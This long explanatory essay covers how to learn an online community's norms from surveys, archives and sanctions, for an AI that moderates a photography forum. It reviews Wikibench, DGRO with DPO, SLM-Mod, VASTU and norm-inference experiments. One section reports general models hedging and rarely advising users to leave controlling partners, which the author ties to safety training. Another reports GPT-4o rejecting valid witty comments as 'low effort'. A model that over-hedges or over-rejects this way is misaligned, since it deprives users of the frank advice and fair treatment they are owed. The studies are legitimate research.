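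### How Wikipedia's editors label edits together

Wikipedia's editors have tried something close to the whole procedure. The site relies on software that flags damaging edits, and volunteers used to label examples for it on a separate website, where one person labeled each edit. For *Wikibench*, Kuo, Kim and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight Wikipedians about what they would prefer and built a new system inside Wikipedia.

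An editor who is already checking recent changes can add any edit to Wikibench's collection. She labels it damaging or not damaging, says whether its author acted in good or bad faith, marks her confidence and can leave a note. This is her *individual label*, and nobody else can change it. Each edit also has one *primary label*, which is supposed to state the consensus. It starts as the first editor's label, and anyone may then change it. Wikibench never sets the primary label by majority, because of Wikipedia's principle that "polling is not a substitute for discussion".

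If an editor's label differs from the primary one, she gets a message inviting her to discuss the edit on its talk page. When somebody changes the primary label, the software notifies the people who had already labelled that edit. To help editors find the edits they disagree on most, a public table ranks edits by the standard deviation of their labels. A confident label counts as +1 or −1, and an unsure one as +0.5 or −0.5. An edit scores 1 if its labels are evenly split between +1 and −1, and 0 if they are all identical.

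Twelve editors used the system for a week. The researchers asked each editor for at least ten labels and three discussions a day on five days, and the group collected 757 edits. Of the edits added while all twelve were active, 79% received labels from two or more people. Editors agreed confidently on most edits that had several labels. When they disagreed and were unsure, the edit itself was probably ambiguous, but when they disagreed confidently, Kuo and colleagues think a real difference of view is more likely. One such edit split a link in two. Some editors called it damaging because it broke the style guide, while others found the result easier to read and pointed out that the guide wasn't strictly mandatory. On other edits, people agreed but were unsure, and one participant wanted a way to record the group's shared doubt.

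Discussion sometimes brought in a missing fact. One editor saw nothing wrong with a picture added to an article about a Southeast Asian coffee until he read a note from an editor in Singapore saying that it showed a company logo and broke copyright. At other times, discussion exposed a gap in the definition of "damaging". Two editors gave opposite labels to an edit that added links to a passage already full of them. Others joined in, and the group debated what "damaging" meant in general and rewrote the researchers' definition. Under their definition, editors compare an edit with the previous version of the article, not with the best possible edit, and an edit that leaves the article neither better nor worse is not damaging. The forum's members would probably find similar gaps in "low-effort" by their third or fourth argument.

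To test the primary labels, Kuo and colleagues took 90 edits with labels from the old website and found 33 on which Wikibench's labels differed. Five other editors then labeled those 33 through ordinary discussion, without seeing either set of labels. They agreed with Wikibench more often than with the old website. The result is encouraging, but the test was small, and the five came from the same pool of volunteers as the twelve.

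The labels also reversed a comparison between two models. The Wikimedia Foundation had reported that its newer model, which learned from which edits other users had undone, beat the older ORES in almost every test that used undone edits as the answer key. But ORES did better on Wikibench's labels, ranking a random damaging edit above a random harmless one 84% of the time, against 79% for the newer model. In one case the newer model flagged an edit that was fighting vandalism and that the vandal had kept undoing. What editors think of an edit and whether it gets undone can differ enough to change which model looks better.

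The study has limits that the forum should allow for. Editors could see one another's names and labels, and one participant worried that "small guys" would follow the "big guys". The researchers required the discussions and offered to pay for them, so it is unclear how much editors would discuss unprompted. The participants added a statement that their collection was not a representative sample of Wikipedia's edits. On the forum, members should cast their second vote in private too, and the builder should keep the results of both rounds. If five members change their votes after the camera repairer explains frame numbers, they have learned something, but if they do so after a moderator announces his opinion, they may only be deferring to him.

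### Sorting settled cases from contested ones

After the second round, the builder can sort the posts. A reasonable rule would call a post settled if at least 80% of voters give the same answer, most of them are sure of it, and their guesses about how other members would answer match it. A post would count as contested if voters remain divided although they know the relevant facts and are confident. Posts that fit neither description, such as the shelf of cameras that people privately like and publicly avoid, need a separate note. How a model should handle contested posts is a separate problem, but it can't handle them sensibly if the survey has recorded only the majority answer.

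The 80% line is arbitrary, and the number of voters matters at least as much. If the whole forum is evenly split on a post, at least eight of ten randomly chosen members will still vote the same way about 11% of the time. With thirty voters, agreement of 80% or more happens by chance about once in 700 surveys. *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)* (2025) divided its items by the variance of their ratings, with 80% in a consensus group and 20% in a controversial one, but it included items with as few as two ratings, which are weak evidence of a consensus even when they agree. To avoid collecting thirty votes on every post, the forum can start with ten and ask more members only about posts near the line.

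### Strong opinions and later change

The *return potential model*, which the psychologist Jay Jackson proposed in 1966, may help show whether the division over chatbot captions will last. It is a curve showing how much a group approves of different amounts of a behaviour. On the forum, members might mildly dislike a post with no caption, like one with a line of text, like a full paragraph best, and dislike 2,000 words. *Norm intensity* is how strongly the group approves or disapproves at a given point on the curve. *Crystallization* is how closely its members agree at that point.

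Park, Li and colleagues (2024), in *VALUESCOPE*, estimated such curves for six traits in 13 subreddits, using comments posted between 2019 and 2023. The traits were politeness, supportiveness, sarcasm, humour, formality and length. Because a formal comment and a casual one would also differ in other ways, a language model rewrote each comment to change one trait while keeping its meaning. A second model scored how far the trait had changed, and a third, trained on Reddit's upvotes and downvotes, predicted how the subreddit would receive each version. In the paper's illustration, changing "ty!" to "thank you" raises the formality score from 0.2 to 0.4 and the predicted approval from 2 to 5, and the method attributes the 3-point gain to the added formality. Given two real comments, the approval model correctly predicted which had scored higher 73.9% of the time.

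The researchers then asked whether intensity and crystallization could predict how a norm would change. For comments at each level of a trait, they calculated:

intensity = average predicted approval

crystallization = 1 / variance of predicted approval

change = intensity in 2019–2020 − intensity in 2021–2023

For all six traits, higher intensity and lower crystallization went with larger values of change. Park and colleagues conclude that norms are more likely to shift when people feel strongly about them but disagree, as Jackson had expected. If so, a forum could treat strong feelings combined with a split vote as a sign that a norm is still forming.

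The evidence for this is fairly weak. Intensity and crystallization together explained 9% to 28% of the variation in change, depending on the trait. Adding crystallization to intensity raised that share by six percentage points for politeness and supportiveness, but by one point or less for the other four traits. Since crystallization measures agreement, the evidence about disagreement comes mostly from those two traits.

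Another problem with the calculation is that early intensity apparently appears in both the predictor and the outcome. Suppose real approval of sarcasm stays at 2 but is wrongly estimated at 3 early on. The calculated change is then 3 − 2 = 1, and high intensity seems to have predicted a shift that never happened. Outside events could also produce the pattern. Approval of humour and supportiveness on r/democrats and r/republican climbed steeply around the 2020 presidential election and then fell until 2023, so the end of the election may explain part of the measured change.

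The study also doesn't measure agreement between members directly. It calculates crystallization from a model's predictions for different comments, which may vary because some comments are wittier than others rather than because members disagree. If five members love chatbot captions and five hate them, upvotes minus downvotes come to zero, so the split doesn't show in the study's intensity score. It wouldn't show in a reward model's score either.

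The forum's builder can avoid this by asking members to rate each post from −3 to +3. If half of them give the chatbot caption +3 and half give it −3, the average is 0, but the average strength, ignoring the sign, is 3, and the variance is 9. If members also split evenly over the "Kodak or Ilford?" poll but rate it only +1 or −1, the strength and variance are both 1. ValueScope's result is a reason to make the chatbot caption, rather than the poll, the first priority for another survey in two or three months. The result isn't strong enough to predict which side will win, or that either will.

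## Learning from what the community keeps and removes

The survey gives the forum's builder good judgements on about a hundred posts. The archive holds many thousands more and already records which ones members answered, upvoted or ignored. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (DGRO), propose a way to train a language model on such a record without asking anyone for labels. DGRO assumes that the replies a community accepts tend to resemble one another, so a new reply is probably acceptable if it resembles many of them.

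DGRO trains a model to write replies rather than delete posts. Suppose the builder also wants help with beginners' questions, and a model has drafted two answers to the member with the blank roll. One asks her to check the edge of the film for frame numbers, and the other tells her to buy a digital camera.

### From accepted replies to preference pairs

The software first turns every past question and every accepted reply into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then finds the 150 past questions whose embeddings are closest to the new question's and collects their accepted replies. The measure of acceptance depends on what the site records, such as upvotes or whether the thread continued.

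Next it measures how closely those accepted replies crowd around each draft. A *kernel* turns each distance d into a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the distance grows:

k(d) = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

The *bandwidth* σ controls how fast the kernel k shrinks with distance, and a draft's score is the average of k over the collected replies. For simplicity, this example uses σ = 0.5 and three accepted replies instead of 150. The draft about frame numbers lies at distances 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 from them, which gives kernel values of 0.92, 0.84 and 0.73 and a score of about 0.83. The draft about digital cameras lies at 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, which gives 0.28, 0.20 and 0.14 and a score of about 0.20. With σ = 1 the two scores would be 0.95 and 0.67, so too wide a bandwidth makes almost anything look acceptable. Gerard and Volkova set σ from the typical distance in the data.

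The software now records the first draft as preferred and the second as dispreferred, although nobody has judged either. It does the same for many other questions and trains the model on the pairs by *direct preference optimization*, or DPO. Reinforcement learning from human feedback needs a separate reward model, but *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed that builders can leave it out and train the language model on the pairs themselves. DPO keeps an unchanged copy of the model, called the reference model, and defines a reply's reward as

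r(reply) = β × log(probability now / probability under the reference model)

where β is a constant that the builder chooses. These rewards go into the same formula as the reward model's scores, which compares e^r for the two replies, and training adjusts the model so that the formula favours the preferred reply. At the start nothing has changed, both rewards are 0, and the formula gives 50%. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the frame-number draft while halving that of the other, the formula gives 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 80%. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the comparison with the reference model also limits how far the new model can move from the old one.

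DPO in this form uses only which draft scored higher, so it treats a pair with scores of 0.83 and 0.20 the same as a pair with scores of 0.51 and 0.50. A small chance difference in the archive can therefore become a training example.

### What a low score means

A density score measures how familiar something is, and a welcome post can be unfamiliar. The builder could score posts the same way as replies, by their distance from posts that stayed up. Suppose a member uploads a recording of her camera's shutter and asks whether the slow speeds sound right. The regulars would be delighted, but nobody has posted a recording before. The nearest accepted posts may therefore lie at distances of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, giving hers a score of 0.20, no better than an advertisement for sunglasses. If software deleted whatever scored low, recordings would never enter the archive and the next one would score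 just as badly. This is one route to lock-in. It would be much safer to send low-scoring posts to a moderator.

The chatbot captions show the opposite error. A fluent caption about light and grain reads like hundreds that members have welcomed, so it will probably score high. But members are arguing about who wrote the caption, and an embedding of the text may contain little information about that.

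Scores also become arbitrary when none of the drafts is close to anything the community has accepted. In Gerard and Volkova's example, members of an eating-disorder community were discussing whether it was safe to buy semaglutide, a weight-loss drug, from pharmacies that mix their own. In one computer-generated draft, a self-described pharmacist asked whether there was a shortage. The other draft explained what a keto diet is. Neither addressed the safety question, but the keto draft scored higher and would have gone into training as the preferred one.

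A small forum will often have this problem. If only 12 threads in the archive concern blank rolls, 138 of the 150 nearest questions are about something else. The builder could collect fewer neighbours, since accuracy in the paper's tests varied by only a few points over a wide range of neighbourhood sizes, but 12 threads would still be little evidence.

### Testing density against Reddit's votes

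To test whether density corresponds to what communities like, Gerard and Volkova needed cases where the community's preference was already known. They used a dataset of 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments released by Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues at Stanford. Both comments in a pair reply to the same post, and a label records which one scored higher. The dataset includes only pairs in which the higher-scoring comment was posted later, because earlier comments have more time to collect votes.

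Gerard and Volkova embedded the training comments, both winners and losers, without using the labels. They then checked how often the winner of an unseen pair lay in a denser region than the loser. They describe choosing five subreddits but report results for seven. Across the seven, the winner lay in the denser region 64% of the time on average, from 57% on r/AskCulinary to 72% on r/AskHistorians. Guessing would get 50%, and a reward model trained on people's votes averaged 72%.

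When they measured density against a random sample of all the subreddit's comments instead of those from similar threads, the average fell to 57%. For the forum, this suggests that an acceptable reply to a question about developing times may look nothing like an acceptable reply to a portrait. Another baseline, which copied the majority label of similar past pairs, got only 52%. That was hardly a fair comparison, because the labels record whether comment A or comment B won, and the dataset assigns those letters at random.

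Density did better where one comment had far outscored the other, and this tendency was statistically significant in four of the seven subreddits. The method is therefore most reliable on roughly the cases that a survey would show to be settled.

The dataset contains only comments that were to some extent welcome, a limitation that matters a great deal for moderation. Stanford's researchers included a comment only if its score was at least 2, which means at least one person had upvoted it. Density can often pick the more popular of two such comments, but these tests don't show whether it can separate welcome comments from the ones that moderators delete.

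Gerard and Volkova then used DPO to train one copy of Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on pairs chosen using density scores and another on the real votes. They report that the first copy recovered a substantial fraction of the second's accuracy on unseen pairs. Four other base models gave results within 0.6 percentage points of Pythia's. The density scores needed only 50 to 1,450 training pairs, depending on the subreddit, to come within 5% of their best accuracy.

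### Eating-disorder support and conflict forums

The method is meant for communities that have no labels. The researchers tested it on four sets of posts. Three came from eating-disorder support groups on Reddit, Twitter and specialised forums, where asking people to rate sensitive posts might do harm. The fourth came from groups on VKontakte, a Russian social network, that document an ongoing conflict. Three commercial language models judged pairs of replies for relevance and *authenticity*, meaning whether a reply had the community's usual tone and manner. Each model judged every pair three times. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the DGRO model won.

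| Community | Against the untrained model | Against a model shown examples in its prompt | Against a model trained to imitate members' posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders, Reddit | 75.4 | 65.8 | 53.8 |
| Eating disorders, forums | 72.2 | 64.1 | 57.6 |
| Eating disorders, Twitter | 76.1 | 66.3 | 56.9 |
| Conflict groups, VKontakte | 80.7 | 59.9 | 55.3 |

The last column matters most to a builder because it compares DGRO with training a model to imitate members' posts, a simpler way to use the same archive. DGRO's lead there is small. On Reddit the margin of error is 3.1 points, so 53.8% is barely distinguishable from a tie (the paper's text gives 58.8% for the same comparison). Most of the improvement over the untrained model probably comes from training on the community's writing, and density adds a little more.

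The judges' verdicts are also rather uncertain. Three experts per community compared 200 examples and agreed only moderately (0.46 after correcting for chance). The language models matched the experts' majority in 78% of cases, but the experts compared a model's reply with a real member's, whereas the table compares models with one another. The judges also didn't have to be members. A reply can sound just like a member's and still be unwelcome because software wrote it. On a forum already quarrelling over chatbot captions, sounding authentic might make matters worse.

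### Small models trained on removals

DGRO learns only from what a community accepted. Newcomers also learn from being refused, and a deletion log records those refusals. Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024) argued for using such logs in *SLM-Mod*, at a time when many people expected large general models to take over moderation. They used the Reddit removals that Chandrasekharan and colleagues had collected in 2016 and 2017, taking 10,000 comments from each of 15 subreddits, half of them removed. They trained a separate copy of each of three small open models on each subreddit's data. They also gave the subreddit's rules to GPT-4o and other large models and asked for a decision without further training.

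The best small model, Mistral NeMo, agreed with the moderators on 77.9% of comments, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o. Most of the difference came from removed comments, of which Mistral caught 77.7% and GPT-4o caught 44.7%. On r/askscience, where moderators apply an unusually strict standard, GPT-4o caught 13%. Adding two or four examples to the large models' prompts didn't close the gap.

Low-effort posts are much rarer in the forum's month than removals were in this data. Mistral would find about 39 of the 50 low-effort posts and wrongly flag about 213 others, while GPT-4o would find 22 and wrongly flag about 132. Only about one in seven of either model's flags would be right. The advantage of Mistral, the small model, is that it misses fewer of these posts, so it is better suited to flagging posts for moderators to review than to deleting them automatically.

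On r/changemyview, where people invite others to change their minds, the small models were too quick to flag short comments, including a harmless "Very succinctly stated". The forum's blank-roll post, with only two words of text, would be at similar risk. Members of that subreddit award a "delta" to whoever changes their mind, and moderators had removed a number of joke awards. The small models flagged other joke awards that had stayed up. These flags looked like errors, but Zhan and colleagues concluded that the moderators had probably missed those awards.

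The comparison is now mainly of historical interest because the large models date from 2024 and the comments are older. Zhan and colleagues warn that a model trained on one period may not fit a community's later norms. The share of removals that GPT-4o caught also fell from 55.7% to 44.7% between two releases three months apart, on the same prompt and comments.

The same group later studied what communities reward rather than what they remove. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell valued comments, those in the top 5% of a subreddit's scores, from ordinary ones in the bottom 70%. A small model trained separately on each subreddit ranked a random valued comment above a random ordinary one 74% of the time. GPT-4o did so at most 62% of the time, even when given the subreddit's description and the preceding comment. With the simplest prompts, general models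 rejected more than 80% of the valued comments.

The researchers read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it often dismissed brief, witty comments as "low effort". A forum that gives a general model that phrase as its rule should expect the same mistake. A current model might judge jokes better, since the newest one in the study was GPT-5-mini, a small model that did worse than GPT-4o. Some of what the trained models learned was not specific to one subreddit. A model trained on all 15 subreddits together scored 73%, only a point below the separately trained ones. The case for community-specific data is therefore stronger against prompting than against training on data from other communities. *CommunityBench* (2026) would allow a broader check, because its 12,149 test items come from 6,919 communities.

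### General models on one advice forum

Prompted models can also differ from a community in a consistent direction. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared the top-voted advice on r/relationship_advice with answers from four inexpensive models to the same 11,565 posts. The models mentioned warning signs such as manipulation about as often as people did, but they were much less likely to advise leaving. In one post, a woman's husband monitored her phone and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top commenter called this controlling behaviour and told her to start making an exit plan. GPT-4.1-nano suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps counselling.

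Van Nuenen measured this with a *leave ratio*, which divides the number of words such as "leave" and "break up" by the total number of those words and words such as "stay" and "communicate". The top comments had a ratio of 0.58, and the models ranged from 0.20 to 0.40. On 153 posts where at least 70% of the comments leaned towards leaving, the top comments reached 0.87 and the models 0.34 to 0.57. The gap was wider on these posts, where the community was more certain, and van Nuenen interprets this as a limit on how directive the models will be, probably a result of safety training.

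The ratios also fit a milder explanation. The models became more directive on the clear posts too, and on average they stayed at about half the community's ratio, both on those 153 posts and overall. That looks more like a constant proportional reduction than a ceiling. The gap in points was also likely to grow, because van Nuenen selected the posts by how strongly the comments favoured leaving. Either way, the models' advice followed a different standard from the subreddit's.

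When van Nuenen told the models to answer as a commenter on the subreddit would, their gap with the community shrank by 38% in recommendations to leave and by 48% in hedging. But the gap widened in how they gave permission. They offered more sympathy and comparatively little of the "you can leave" found in the top comments. An instruction to "moderate like a film photographer" may likewise change a model's tone more than its decisions.

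This doesn't show that the subreddit gives better advice. Van Nuenen doesn't treat it as a gold standard, because its members hear only one side of a stranger's story and its voters reward certainty. Members also agree most readily on posts that fit a familiar pattern, such as controlling behaviour, which accounted for 28% of the high-consensus posts but only 8% of all posts. A model trained on the subreddit's accepted replies would presumably learn to advise leaving more often, and it would then match the archive better whether or not the advice was wise.

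### Acceptance and endorsement

A community *accepts* a post when the post stays up and people respond to it. It *endorses* a post when members who thought about it would say that it belongs there. Data on which posts stay up and get responses measures only acceptance, which can differ from endorsement in several ways.

The most ordinary distortion in a community's record comes from visibility. A good question posted at three in the morning may get no replies, and the archive will make it look unwanted. Earlier votes also influence later ones. Stanford's researchers warn that Reddit shows scores publicly and that a high score attracts more upvotes, so their labels may differ from what people would choose independently. On a forum of 4,000 members, a dozen friends who agreed to upvote each other's chatbot captions could noticeably shift the record.

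The data also reflects who has power in the community. Five moderators decide what stays on the photography forum, and a few dozen regulars probably cast most of the votes. Members who only read add almost nothing to the data, although the model will affect them too.

Members leaving can also change what a model learns. Suppose that ten active members enjoy sarcastic replies to beginners and ten dislike them. Six of those who dislike them get tired of it and leave. Support for sarcasm among active members rises from 50% to 71% (10 out of 14), although nobody has changed their mind. A model trained on the following year's archive will learn that the forum likes sarcasm, with no record of why the six left.

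Gerard and Volkova raise most of these objections themselves. They reply that acceptance is a "descriptive signal" that shows how norms operate in practice and should not be mistaken for endorsement or consent. This is true of the archive, and it makes DGRO a reasonable tool for studying a community. It is a weaker defence of training a model, because once the software has marked a reply as preferred, DPO makes similar replies more likely, whatever the researchers call the signal. The method also depends on what they call the acceptance–preference correspondence, the assumption that replies a community repeatedly accepts are more likely to be ones it prefers. Without it, there would be no reason to treat the denser draft as the better one.

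The tests on Reddit can't settle the matter, because votes are also acceptance data. If the members who disliked sarcasm had left r/AskCulinary before the dataset's comments were collected, both the density scores and the votes used to check them would favour sarcasm, so the method would look accurate.

Gerard and Volkova advise against using DGRO across a whole platform. They describe it as an analytical tool that isn't ready to deploy unless a community has consented and has ways to object. They also recommend explicit human supervision for communities that are small, polarised or changing quickly. The photography forum is small, and it is polarised over chatbot captions.

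The archive is still worth using there, provided the builder checks it against people's judgments. She can compute density scores for the posts in her survey and look for posts where the scores and the survey answers disagree. Camera shelves should be one such case, because members like them but avoid posting them, so the archive holds few similar posts and a new one would score low. She can also write to some of the members who stopped posting last year and ask them to judge the same posts.

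## Learning a hidden norm from sanctions

A newcomer to the photography forum has never seen its deletion log, but she can still learn its norms. If the regulars ignore her first three posts, she will look at the posts they answer and try to work out what hers lacked. A model that could do the same would need much less acceptance data than a classifier does. Gillian Hadfield and her colleagues use the term *normative competence* for the ability to work out from interaction alone what a group enforces, and to adjust to it. In the preprint *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models have this ability.

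### A debate with an unstated entry rule

In the experiment, three language models discuss hard multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Two copies of GPT-5-nano are the established members, and their instructions include a norm. The newcomer is Gemma 3 4B, a small open model whose instructions don't mention the norm. Each model writes an answer with its reasoning and revises it over three rounds. The members share their reasoning with the newcomer only if its last message followed the norm. Otherwise they reply "No response." without explaining why. The newcomer gets more questions right when it can read the members' reasoning, so it has an incentive to learn the norm.

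The newcomer works through 50 questions. At first it mostly watches the members talk to each other, and it takes part more often as the questions go on.

The researchers deliberately used 48 arbitrary norms, because a model could follow a norm like "be polite" without learning anything from the group. They adapted 38 from a test of how well models follow instructions. These include norms such as including a dagger symbol, staying under 30 words, using the word "true" exactly twice or beginning with "Great question!". The other ten use invented words. For example, one requires an answer to begin with "gramblix", and another requires "velmish" in place of "a". Human groups also enforce arbitrary rules, such as dress codes and greetings.

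As a baseline, the researchers gave the newcomer a record of its last ten debates and no other help. Its accuracy stayed below 30%, and it rarely followed the norm even when they used Claude Sonnet, a far stronger model. Wynn and colleagues conclude that a model needs a separate component for learning norms. But in the baseline's instructions, they never suggested that there was a norm. They only told the newcomer to look for constructive ways to restart a discussion if the others wouldn't engage. Three of the four components they then tried came with an explicit hint that the group followed a hidden rule, which may account for part of their advantage.

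### Four ways to infer the norm

Wynn and colleagues call such a component a *normative module*. It edits the newcomer's draft to fit the norm before the members see it. The simplest version, *direct edit*, reads transcripts of the members' debates and rewrites the draft to match their way of communicating, without stating a rule. *Infer and edit* summarises the norm in a sentence or two, then edits the draft to match. The *theory of mind* module records its best guess at the norm and what remains uncertain, estimates what each member believes the norm is and how strongly that member enforces it, and combines these into a rule. The *contrastive* module compares the members' debates with exchanges in which the newcomer got no useful answer, to find what the newcomer's messages lacked.

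Direct edit did best, with 61% of messages following the norm on average. Infer and edit depended heavily on the model inside the module. It reached 63% with Gemma 4 31B, but 12% with GPT-5-nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B, probably because a wrong summary in the first step spoils the edit in the second. Across all four modules, Gemma 4 31B averaged 69% and the other two models about 35%. More elaborate reasoning about other minds added little in a smaller test on six norms with Qwen3 8B, where the theory of mind module scored 20%, and 21% when asked what the members thought of the newcomer.

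The kind of norm mattered as much as the module. These averages cover different modules and models, and some of the categories overlap.

| Kind of norm | Example | Messages that followed it |
|---|---|---|
| A single small insertion | Include a check mark | 61% |
| An invented word in a fixed place | Begin with "gramblix" | about 45% |
| A minimum count | Use "correct" at least twice | 42% |
| Control over the whole answer | Stay under 30 words | 32% |
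| Replacing a word throughout | Write "velmish" for "a" | 30% |
| An exact count | Use "true" exactly twice | 17% |

A low score doesn't always mean the model failed to learn the norm. A module may have learned that "true" has to appear exactly twice and still miscount. Some differences in score are hard to explain by the norm itself. With Qwen3 8B, direct edit followed the rule about opening with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but the same rule with "zorbax" only 2% of the time.

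The modules' instructions also conflicted with some of the norms. The contrastive module had to edit messages into plain text with "no special characters", although about a third of the norms require a symbol or an emoji. This may explain some of its many zero scores. The theory of mind module was told to ignore differences in length, although two of the norms set a word limit. A second listing in the paper gives lower rates for some of the same norms, such as 55% instead of 79% for the check mark, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

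### Copying habits that nobody enforces

Groups also have many habits that aren't norms. One regular on the photography forum might end every post with the name of her camera, and another might write only in lower case. A newcomer who mistook these habits for rules would only look odd, but a moderating model that did so might delete good posts because they didn't name a camera.

To test for this, Wynn and colleagues gave individual members habits taken from the same list as the norms. In one debate, the members answered only messages that contained a lightning bolt. Some members also habitually used a star, the word "side" or the invented word "velmish", but they did not penalize anyone for leaving these out. The researchers counted a newcomer's message as *over-imitation* if it copied at least one habit.

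Models that followed the norm better also copied the habits more. In the lightning-bolt debate, the theory of mind module correctly identified the lightning bolt, but its description of the norm also required the star, "side" and "velmish". The description included made-up purposes for them, such as using stars for secondary points in a list. In another debate, the contrastive module missed the real norm, which was to include a star, and named only "velmish". Attending to sanctions reduced the copying somewhat but didn't stop it.

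The paper also reports that many models copied habits more often than they followed the norm. This sounds worse than it is. Suppose each message has a 50% chance of following the norm and an independent 50% chance of copying each of three habits. The model will then copy at least one habit in 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of its messages. Models can also use an ordinary word such as "side" by chance. The modules' written descriptions are better evidence of copying, because they list the habits as requirements.

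Copying everything can be sensible when it takes little effort. A star adds almost no work, while a newcomer that misses the real norm loses the whole discussion. The researchers therefore ran a version with habits that take many words, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps, and limited the newcomer to 200 words. Both the newcomer and its module knew about the limit. A sonnet takes about 110 words, so a newcomer that could tell norms from habits would drop the sonnet and keep the norm. Instead, accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply with nearly every module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest of the module models, both fell by more than half whichever module it was running.

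Wynn and colleagues conclude that what had looked like norm learning was indiscriminate imitation. Accuracy fell most where over-imitation had been highest, which supports their conclusion, but the evidence is indirect. Breaking the norm cuts the newcomer off from the members' reasoning, so worse norm-following alone would lower accuracy. The sonnets and timelines also make the transcripts much longer, so a module could miss a single dagger in them even if it copied nothing.

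### The comparison with children

In the usual experiment on over-imitation, as Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe it, someone shows children a pointless action followed by a useful one that produces a reward, and most children copy both. If a puppet then skips the pointless action, children often tell it that it has made a mistake. They seem to copy the whole sequence because they have guessed that it is the norm. Wynn and colleagues cite earlier work by the same group in which preschoolers copied fewer pointless actions when copying had a material cost, and argue that the models lack this selectivity.

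Other research makes the contrast less sharp. Zhao (2023) reports that when a demonstration had an explicit goal, such as building a tower, children imitated it closely despite significant material costs. *Social Learning in the Real-World* describes high levels of over-imitation among both children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment. Chimpanzees may be more selective than either. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* recounts a study in which chimpanzees went straight for the goal while children of three and four copied the unnecessary steps. Wynn and colleagues didn't give people their debate task, so it is unclear how much better people would do.

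Newer models may also be better than these results suggest. In *NormGym*, the newcomer moves around a simulated café or shop, and a red X appears on any agent that breaks the hidden norm. The researchers took the eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, and it kept its perfect score on six of the eight. The test was small and used only norms the model could already learn. A red X also shows who broke the norm and when, whereas "No response." could refer to anything in a long message. The better result may come from clearer sanctions as well as a stronger model.

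### Would the moderators have removed this post without X?

Wynn and colleagues suggest that their modules should have checked whether the group would have sanctioned the same message without behaviour X. In the lightning-bolt debate, if one member uses a star, the other doesn't, and they keep answering each other, the star can't be what gets a message answered. (The theory of mind module received the members' responses without their names, which made this harder to notice.) A newcomer that puts all four markers in every message will always get an answer but never find out which marker matters. It could instead send four messages, each leaving out a different marker. Only the message without a lightning bolt would get no answer, so the newcomer would be sanctioned once.

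The forum's builder can ask the same question about deletions. Suppose a moderator deletes a phone picture of a newly bought camera, titled "new toy". The phone may have been the problem, or the post may have given other members nothing to discuss. Over several months, members published 100 posts about new purchases, with these results:

| | Posts that asked no question | Posts that asked a question |
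|---|---|---|
| Phone pictures | 27 of 30 deleted (90%) | 1 of 20 deleted (5%) |
| Film scans | 9 of 10 deleted (90%) | 2 of 40 deleted (5%) |

Altogether, the moderators deleted 28 of the 50 phone pictures (56%) and 11 of the 50 scans (22%). They deleted more phone pictures only because the people who post them ask fewer questions. Among posts that asked no question, they deleted scans just as often as phone pictures. A model that looks for what deleted posts have in common could easily miss this and conclude that the forum bans phone pictures. The moderators would probably have deleted "New toy" even if its author had photographed the camera on film and scanned the negative. If she had asked whether its light seals needed replacing, the risk of deletion would have dropped to about 5%.

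The comparison works only if the log contains posts that are similar except in one respect. If nobody had ever posted a scan of a purchase without a question, the builder couldn't use the log to distinguish the two explanations. She could then create the missing examples. She could show the moderators one copy of "new toy" with a question added and another with a scan in place of the phone picture, and ask which they would delete. This would also help her interpret silence, which is a much vaguer sanction than deletion.

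Current models seem to be poor at this kind of comparison. In one *NormGym* episode, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must not move within a distance of six of anyone in another social group. It saw other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without a penalty, but kept its belief until the group penalised one of its own moves. Models' beliefs about the norm generally improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after they saw permitted behaviour. People who did the same task said they relied mainly on watching others, or on both watching others and their own experience.

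The researchers trained a small model to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' actions, then tested it on norms it hadn't seen. Training raised its success rate only from 0% to 13.7%, and the model still made almost no use of what other agents did. This is a serious weakness for a model that moderates a forum, because the forum's log consists entirely of other people's posts.

### Earlier agents that learned from a group

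*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) points out that a sanction is evidence that a norm exists and also gives people a reason to comply. Earlier agents used sanctions in both ways, but a moderating model mainly needs them as evidence.

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) placed agents in a simulated world where they plant and eat berries and can zap one another. Every agent can see every zap. If an agent could have zapped another and didn't, that counts as approval, so the agents' data include both permitted and punished behaviour. From these data, each agent trains a classifier to predict what the group will punish. The agent then gets a small bonus for zapping when the classifier predicts disapproval, and a penalty for zapping otherwise.

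Groups of these agents were more likely than groups without the classifier to agree on one colour of berry, and they collected more reward. But some groups settled on blue berries, although every agent preferred either red or green. In a second game, about cleaning up pollution, agents learned less well when they saw only the sanctions near them. The gains in that game also faded unless the researchers stopped training the classifier after a certain point. One explanation they suggest is that once agents stop doing what the group forbids, the classifier gets no new examples of it and may stop classifying it as forbidden.

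A newcomer also has to learn whose disapproval matters. For *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) simulated a farming village in which several chieftains each announce which fruit to pick, but the villagers follow only one of them. Before acting, the newcomer predicts whether the villagers and each chieftain would criticise the action. It then gives more weight to the chieftains whose verdicts match the villagers' criticism. With this module, the newcomer chose the right fruit at least 90% of the time in every condition, while the same agent without it often failed. The villagers followed fixed scripts and the researchers ran each condition only three times. But the same problem arises on the forum, where a complaint from a respected regular is better evidence of a norm than one from a member who complains about everything.

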